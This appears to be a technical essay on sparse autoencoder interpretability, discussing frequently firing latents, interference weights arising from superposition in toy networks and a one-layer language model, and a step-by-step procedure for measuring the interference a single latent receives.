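A latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens may have a threshold that is too low, or it may track something relevant to many tokens, such as their position in a sentence. In that second case, its strongest examples look unrelated, and a rater who expects a topic will call it uninterpretable.

In the JumpReLU study, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders with about 70 active latents had a small, separate peak of very frequent latents. Gated autoencoders lacked this peak but had more latents than the others firing on between 1% and 10% of tokens. If low thresholds fully explained the very frequent latents, one might expect firing rates to spread out smoothly, so the separate peak suggests a different kind of latent. But interference also varies between latents, and the frequency counts alone don't settle whether low thresholds are the full explanation.

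With 70 of about 131,000 latents active per token, a latent fires on 0.05% of tokens on average. If its readings were pure normally distributed interference, that rate would correspond to a threshold of 3.3σ, and a rate of 10% to only 1.3σ. A frequent latent with a threshold this low relative to its own interference is suspicious. If its readings instead form a separate high group, or if removing it changes the model's predictions in a consistent way, it probably has a function.

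### Interference in the weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that exist only because features share dimensions. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the effective weight from feature j to output i is w_i · w_j, the overlap of their directions. The network is only supposed to copy each feature to its own output, so most of the weights between different features are noise, and removing them would reduce the loss or leave it nearly unchanged.

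Olah and colleagues compared this network with the 2023 one-layer language model. In the language model, each latent raises or lowers the score of every next token. These effects form a large cluster near zero, and the Hebrew latent also has a small separate cluster of effects on mostly Hebrew tokens. A toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions produced a similar pattern when the team stopped its training early. In the toy network, the team could also tell which weights were useful. When they trained a second toy network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both networks and the interference weights didn't match. In the language model, too, the effects in the small cluster agreed between two training runs, while those near zero were largely unrelated.

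This is fairly good evidence that interference weights exist in a real model, although it rests on resemblance. Olah and colleagues call their note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

A simple cut-off on weight size doesn't always separate useful weights from interfering ones. For the base64 latent, the two overlap in size. The team reproduced this with a second toy network, trained on random connections between 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, but the resemblance again disappeared with full training. They tried to identify useful weights by size, average effect and how often the weight mattered, and measured precision and recall for each rule. They argued that recall was the wrong target, since losing an important weight is much worse than losing a negligible one. The same argument supports weighting missed activations by their magnitude.

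Interference weights are fixed once the network is trained, but interference in the activations changes with the input. A large interference weight has no effect while its feature is absent, and many small ones can add up to a false positive. In the first toy network, two features are active on average. With random directions and magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, a typical overlap is about 0.22 and σ is about 0.18. With 20 active features, the overlaps would be the same but σ would be 0.58. Finding interference weights is therefore evidence that features overlap, but we can't infer from it how often a latent's readings cross its threshold.

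Comparing two training runs could also help explain weak activations. A weak activation caused by the concept should also appear in the matching latent of a second language model, while one caused by overlap may not, because the second model may arrange its features differently. In the one-layer study, the Arabic latents from two models had a correlation of 0.91, and the second was more precise at activations between 0 and 1. This suggests that some of the first latent's weak activations were accidental, but each model also had its own autoencoder, which could account for the difference. Features that often occur together may also overlap in both models, so the comparison might miss some accidental activations.

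### Measuring the interference on one latent

A direct check would compare a latent's learned threshold with the interference it receives. The average size of that interference is easy to approximate. If directions are spread evenly, σ² is the mean squared activation length divided by d. Templeton and colleagues scaled their activations to a mean squared length of d, so σ would be about 1. The JumpReLU study scaled them to a mean squared length of 1, so σ would be about 0.017 for Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions. The starting threshold of 0.001 is about 6% of that.

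Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a single average won't do for 131,000 latents. A measurement for one latent could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a feature that the text defines clearly, such as Arabic script, and label a large sample of tokens.
2. Record the latent's pre-activation on tokens with and without the feature, including tokens on which it stays silent.
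3. Subtract the average pre-activation of the tokens without the feature from θ, and divide by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of the encoder's bias and the length of its direction.
4. Vary θ with all weights fixed, and count false positives and missed activations at each value.
5. Calculate how much the other active latents should add to each pre-activation, given their values and the overlaps between their decoder directions and this latent's encoder direction. Compare the result with the readings on tokens without the feature.

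The sample has to be large because the errors that matter are rare. If the latent fires on 0.05% of tokens without Arabic script, a million tokens contain about 500 false positives. Only about 1,300 of the million tokens are Arabic, so precision would be 72% even with perfect recall. A bell curve fitted to the middle of the distribution may badly misestimate how often such rare activations occur, so the false positives have to be counted directly.

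The labels remain the weakest part of the procedure. A language model may represent Arabic while it reads an English sentence about translation, and a label based on the text would then be "absent" even though the feature is present. Step 5 can help find these cases. If the other latents account for a high reading, interference is the likely cause. Otherwise, the feature may be present, or the reading may come from features that the dictionary lacks. Repeating the measurement with a larger dictionary would help distinguish these two possibilities, provided the new latents don't absorb part of the feature.
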